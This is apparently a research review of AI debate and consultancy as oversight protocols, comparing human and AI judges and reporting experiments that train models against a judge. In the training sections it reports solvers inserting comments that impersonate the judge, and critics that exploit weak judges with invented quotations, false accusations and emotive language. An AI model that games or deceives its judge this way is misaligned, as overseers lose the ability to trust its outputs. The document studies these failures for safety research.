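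The results also don't show a consistent difference between people and models. GPT-5.2 corrected a larger share of its mistakes than people did and changed almost none of its right answers.

Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the facts in their debates were probably in the models' training data. A participant who had never heard of Concorde learned something new, but a model that already knew about it mostly got a well-argued case for the wrong answer. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, neither the human nor the AI judges knew the hidden stories, and debate helped both.

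Small open models are a clearer exception. Debate lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but only Gemma's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. Position bias caused much of the loss in accuracy. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second.

### Did debate beat consultancy with people?

Carro and colleagues report that debate significantly improved human judges' accuracy and consultancy did not. They don't report a direct test of one against the other, so this doesn't show that debate was better than consultancy. The two groups' accuracy also differed by ten points at the start. Most of that difference came from participants with a false general belief, who were right 20.0% of the time before debate and 37.5% of the time before consultancy.

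In a rough comparison based on the published figures, the debate group was 8.9 points more accurate than the consultancy group after the protocols, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). Debate's advantage in improvement was 18.8 points (p ≈ 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests). Measuring improvement partly accounts for the groups' different starting points, but a group that happens to start unusually low tends to improve even if the protocol has no effect.

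Including another 232 participants, who read a debate and answered alone before a group discussion, reduces that problem. This brings the number of people who read a debate to 324, and their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The gain is ten points instead of sixteen, from a starting point much closer to that of the consultancy group, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, debate's advantage over consultancy is then 12.7 points and no longer significant (p ≈ 0.10), mainly because only 80 people took part in consultancy.

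The benefit of debate was that people kept more of their right answers. They gave up 44% of their right answers after talking to a consultant, compared with 16% after a debate in the larger group. They corrected slightly more wrong answers after consultancy than after debate. Consultancy also left people more confident but no more accurate, with average confidence rising from 57 to 73 out of 100.

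The corrected p-values also need care, because they depend on which tests are corrected together. To guard against chance findings, the researchers used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a set by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. For people, they corrected within and across protocols, while for models they corrected separately for each research question. An exact test on the published counts gives the following uncorrected p-values.

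| Change in accuracy | p before correction | p as published |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 0.008 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 0.017 | 0.068 |

Sonnet's accuracy fell by 7.8 points after consultancy and 6.3 points after debate. Only the larger fall was significant, but the two falls are too similar to justify ranking the protocols. Sonnet was the only AI judge the researchers tested under consultancy, so the finding that debate had no advantage with AI judges comes from a single model.

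### Can a judge's beliefs reverse the ranking?

To make models start closer to where people do, Carro and colleagues also told each model in its prompt that it held either the true or the false general belief. This brought all five proprietary models close to 50% accuracy before the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, similar to the ten-point gain for people. The other three barely changed.

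With Claude Sonnet 4, the better protocol depended on which belief the prompt supplied. The table gives accuracy after each protocol.

| General belief | People, consultancy | People, debate | Sonnet 4, consultancy | Sonnet 4, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 58.3% | 70.2% | 75.0% | 93.4% |
| False | 34.4% | 44.4% | 21.0% | 8.1% |

Sonnet judged better with debate when its belief was true, and with consultancy when its belief was false. A consultant pulled Sonnet towards the answer the consultant was defending, which did harm when Sonnet was right and some good when Sonnet was wrong. In a debate, one debater always agreed with Sonnet, which probably made its belief easier to keep. Recchia and colleagues had warned about this kind of confirmation bias in people.

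The overall ranking therefore depends on how many judges start with a true belief. If *g* is that share, debate wins when

93.4*g* + 8.1(1 − *g*) > 75.0*g* + 21.0(1 − *g*)

which means when *g* is above about 41%. The experiment gave half of the judges each belief, so debate finished slightly ahead, by 50.8% to 48.0%. With one judge in ten holding a true belief, consultancy would have won by about 10 points.

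People showed no such reversal. They were more accurate with debate whichever belief they held. The human groups were small, though, with 32 to 48 people each, and a belief assigned by a prompt isn't much like one a person holds. The prompt told the model to answer from the assigned perspective, ignore its general knowledge and change its mind only for sufficiently strong reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may just have been following instructions. Models' first answers also matched the assigned general belief 87% of the time, while people's first answers matched their own beliefs 67% of the time.

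### Do several judges do better than one?

The researchers also put human judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The same 216 people improved by 13 points individually, so most of the gain came from the debate itself.

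Discussing the debate in chat groups for three to ten minutes did not make people more accurate (63.0% before, 62.2% after), although they became more confident.

Voting did not significantly improve accuracy among AI judges. Discussion helped only panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. When three copies of Sonnet had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not their own was right.

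### Debating claims about COVID-19

The other main study of prior beliefs used a topic on which people already had firm opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 people and selected 68. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

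GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It had web sources for both sides, including misinformation that supported the false versions, while the judges saw only its arguments. Both protocols lasted three rounds and let judges ask questions. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen side. Judges completed 448 sessions of each protocol.

| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
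|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10.1 points |

Debate did better in both groups, but only its advantage among mainstream judges was clearly significant. For the sceptical judges, a figure caption gives p < 0.01 while the main text gives p = 0.2. A rough calculation from the percentages gives about 0.3, so the main text is more likely to be right. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because Rahman and colleagues found no significant result when they tested whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs (p = 0.13).

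As in the 2026 experiment, debate's advantage came from judges keeping more of their right answers. They abandoned 31% of their right answers after consultancy and 15% after debate, but corrected about 45% of their wrong answers under both protocols. An opponent seems to help people mainly by stopping a consultant from talking them out of right answers. Debate's lead might be smaller against open consultancy, but neither study tested that with people.

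However, the comparison had a serious flaw. The researchers ran all the consultancy sessions first, then kept 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a better group with more practice. They started only 1.8 points ahead, so they didn't know much more about the claims, but their skill in dealing with arguments could have raised their accuracy after a debate. Running the protocols in random order with the same judges would have avoided this problem.

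AI judges in this study ranked the protocols the same way as people. Debate beat consultancy with GPT-4o and with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, where the lead was 19 points. Carro and colleagues, however, found a tie for Claude Sonnet 4. The results may differ because the COVID-19 debaters could cite sources that the judges hadn't seen.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges personas that matched the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers see the higher accuracy as promising for automated oversight. But an accurate imitation of the participants should have scored about 70%, so the result is less promising for using personas to predict how people will judge.

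Judges with similar average accuracy can also reach different verdicts. After debates on the same claims, AI judges agreed with the human judges 67.9% of the time without personas and 66.1% with them. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Replacing the people in this experiment with GPT-4o would have left average accuracy almost the same but changed about one verdict in three.

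## Does the ranking change when models are trained against the judge?

Training against the judge can change the ranking. A judge working alone may look adequate at test time but fail once a model learns to exploit it. Debate has held up better in the largest training experiment so far. Rebuttals made no measurable difference at test time but helped in training when the judge was weak. But the evidence comes from only a few experiments, and in one of them the critics learned to exploit the judge.

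### Why a good test score may not last

A test measures the judge on the answers a model writes now, and training changes those answers. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, except that it always accepts a solution that claims an expert has checked it. If one solution in 100 makes this claim, the problem will barely affect the test result. But a model that is right 60% of the time gets only 56% of the possible reward without the claim (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%), and 100% with it. Training will therefore make the claim more common until every solution contains it.

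Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a similar effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, the judge became no more lenient and accuracy rose by about three points. The training method was the same in both cases, so rewarding the judge's approval must have caused the inflated acceptance rate.

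Accuracy was so low because Zhou used an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning. When the model reasoned normally, it was right far more often, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only about 9 to 13 points. A judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so this kind of exploit can add little to the score of a model that makes few mistakes.

Zhou also found a remedy that needs no second model. A judge that had to commit to its own answer before using the model's accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution. The remedy kept working when Zhou used it as the training reward. However, this judge can confirm only answers it can reach itself, so it would reject correct solutions to problems beyond its ability, where a stronger model's help would be most useful.

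### Training debaters on hidden stories

In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported the first clear gain from debate training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B on QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time. They kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained.

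The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates, then debated copies of itself. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from each. They scored each speech by the judge's final confidence in the model's side and trained the model to prefer the better one. They trained consultants in a similar way, but without an opponent.

By the end of self-play, the debater won 67% of its debates against earlier and later versions of itself, up from 31% before. Judges of its debates also became four percentage points more accurate. The consultant became more persuasive too, convincing the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

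Arnesen and colleagues then used two stronger forms of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. The table gives average judge accuracy during training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, in separate sessions with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of debate's nine points came from the judge hearing both sides, which doesn't require the debaters to answer each other. The other two points came from everything else combined, including the effect of training against an opponent.

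The two kinds of training produced different habits. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before self-play. The trained consultant quoted less, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The researchers also showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o judge. Versions of the debater that won more often with the original judge also won more often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

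But the experimenters assigned every answer, so training could improve only the arguments. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said these studies had made the supervisor more accurate, while the real aim was to make the trained model more accurate.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested that aim in 2026 by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out problems by itself.

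In the baseline, the reward was the judge's verdict after reading only the solution. In debate, the judge also read a critique before giving its verdict. In a third condition, an answer key replaced the judge, which gave a rough upper limit on accuracy. The table shows peak accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
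| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than it looks because it divides one small difference by another. The ceiling came from a single training run, and the 95% interval for its accuracy extends down to 75.9%. If the true ceiling were that low, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

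The judge's stability matters more than the two-point gain. The baseline's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall, so only a developer with an answer key could have known to stop training at 72.6%. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so stopping late did much less harm. Debate's practical advantage therefore grows beyond two points as training continues.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% point. The solver did not learn to do this in debate. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. It did this even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, because its reward depended on getting them rejected.

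Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because they keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of the truth. They are less happy with the critic's use of capital letters and its claims of "irrefutable" flaws, which look like attempts to exploit the judge.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy under each protocol peaked at about its usual level. They note that this is a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a habit of deception learned in earlier training.

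A test before training might have missed debate's advantage here. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only when it checks answers better than the judge does, and this model began slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems. Solving and checking are different skills, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a critic that adds little at the start of training may become useful as the model improves.

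### When an extra round helped

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could rarely solve a problem within that limit, so it had to rely more on the debate.

The judge failed fastest without a critic, and adding one slowed the decline. Adding a rebuttal from the solver worked best for both the judge's reliability and the trained model's accuracy, which nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the standard judge. Preliminary runs with the standard judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal, probably because that judge's verdicts were already staying reliable.

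The debates were unimpressive. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal, possibly because a false accusation does less damage when the solver can deny it.

### Did debate win because it trained more slowly?

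Debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and about half of each batch went to the critic, so the solver learned more slowly. A slower run might look more stable because the solver has had less time to find the judge's weaknesses.

The same problem affects the weakened-judge result. Training picks one turn of the exchange at random to improve, so the first answer gets the whole batch in the baseline, half of it with a critic, and a third with a critic and a rebuttal. The protocols that trained the first answer least were also the most stable.

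Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation. Debate's accuracy peaked higher than the baseline's and levelled off about 40% of the way through the run. If debate had only delayed the baseline's decline, its accuracy should have reached the same peak and then fallen. The researchers also paired solvers and critics from different points in training and found that neither was clearly improving by the time accuracy levelled off. But a lower learning rate can sometimes raise a peak by itself. The most direct check would be a baseline run with the lower rate and half the batch, which Kenton and colleagues don't report. It would also help to plot accuracy against how far each model had moved from its starting point, instead of against training steps.

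### When accuracy rose and the judge got worse

A smaller experiment had a less reassuring result. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B on the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. One version of debate ended after the critique, and a longer one added a rebuttal and a final statement by the critic.

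With the weaker judge, the solver's accuracy rose under every protocol. Both versions of debate finished between open consultancy, where the judge read only the solution, and training on verified answers. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the protocols were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could classify almost every solution correctly from the start.

After about 50 steps of training on the longer debate, Llama, the weaker judge, began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it called a solution correct in its first critique and then condemned it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The stronger judge also became more likely to reject correct solutions, but more slowly.

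Accuracy can rise in this situation because training compares each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. If half the attempts are correct, the average is 6%, so correct solutions still get a higher reward than average and wrong ones a lower reward. The protocol would be almost useless for checking a single answer at test time, but for now it would still push the solver in the right direction during training.

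The push weakens as the two acceptance rates converge, and it disappears if the critic wins every time.

Wells and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from their comparison, because the main results come from one random seed and they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They attribute the critic's behaviour to their rules, which give the critic no reward for honesty and always have it speak last.

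### Choosing among samples instead of training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict the effects of training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics.

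Training makes a model more likely to write what the judge rewards. Best-of-*n* selection imitates this by drawing *n* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one the judge likes most. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of choosing the one at rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% in a random draw. The researchers can apply the same pressure to the critic by favouring the critiques most damaging to a solution, so they can strengthen one player without changing the other.

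When the judge saw only the solutions, selection raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic prevented that drop and improved results on the proofs. Adding a rebuttal further improved results on programs and puzzles but worsened them on proofs. Giving the solver extra reasoning tokens to match the length of the debate did not account for the gains on programs and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on proofs.

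Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. Gould and colleagues' method becomes noisier as selection gets stronger and could miss a small effect, so they do not conclude that an adversarial critic is useless. A follow-up analysis posted with the study suggests that most of the critic's benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over many critiques, which evens out the judge's mistakes. A training run that shows the judge one critique per solution would lose much of that benefit.

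One of their examples also shows that a critique can succeed despite wrong arithmetic. A walker starts in the middle of a line of three points and moves at random until it has visited both ends. The proposed program gave an average of 6 steps. A highly rated critique said the answer was 4, and the judge rejected the program. The correct answer is 5, since the first step reaches one end and crossing to the other takes 4 more on average. The judge was right to reject the program, but rewarding this critique would also reward its mistake.

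Selection is also limited as a stand-in for training because it doesn't let a model learn a trick on one question and reuse it on another. This matters because exploits may spread easily between questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of their data, its mathematical skill generalised much less well to new problems, but its ability to convince the judge suffered less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas the mathematics differs.

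### Why do the results disagree?

The three experiments differ in the tasks, the judges and the restrictions on the players.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-*n* selection |
| Room to improve | About a third of problems unsolved at the start | Little, unless the model's reasoning is cut short | Questions the model solved at most 60% of the time |
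| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reasons before ruling | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, which answers in one word |
| Limits on the players | Critiques of 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens for each piece of reasoning or speech | No hidden reasoning |
| Result for the critic | Helped, and the judge stayed reliable for longer | Solver improved, but the judge rejected more correct answers | Helped on average, but selecting stronger critiques added almost nothing |

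Kenton and colleagues stress starting ability, arguing that Qwen3-30B had already mastered most of MATH and that this is probably why Wells and colleagues held it back with the token limit. If so, some of the rise in accuracy may have come from the model learning to fit its solutions within the limit. The critic would also have had few real mistakes to find, so harsh language would have been its best way to win.

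Wells and colleagues blame the fact that the critic speaks last and gains only when the judge rejects a solution. These two features can't be a sufficient explanation, because the main debate condition of Kenton and colleagues had both, yet the judge performed much better. The length limit on critiques is a more likely cause, because removing it let the critic dominate in that experiment too. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens, which is several times as much text as the 150 words Kenton and colleagues allowed. The judge's ability probably matters as well, since the weaker judge was easier to sway in both training experiments.

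The studies also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Gould and colleagues got nearly all of debate's benefit from a critic that was only prompted. Both could be right if a fixed critic works until the solver learns what the critic overlooks, and selecting from 50 solutions may never reveal those oversights. An experimenter could test this by training the same solver once against a fixed critic and once against a learning one, with the same number of solver updates, and continuing well past the first peak in accuracy.
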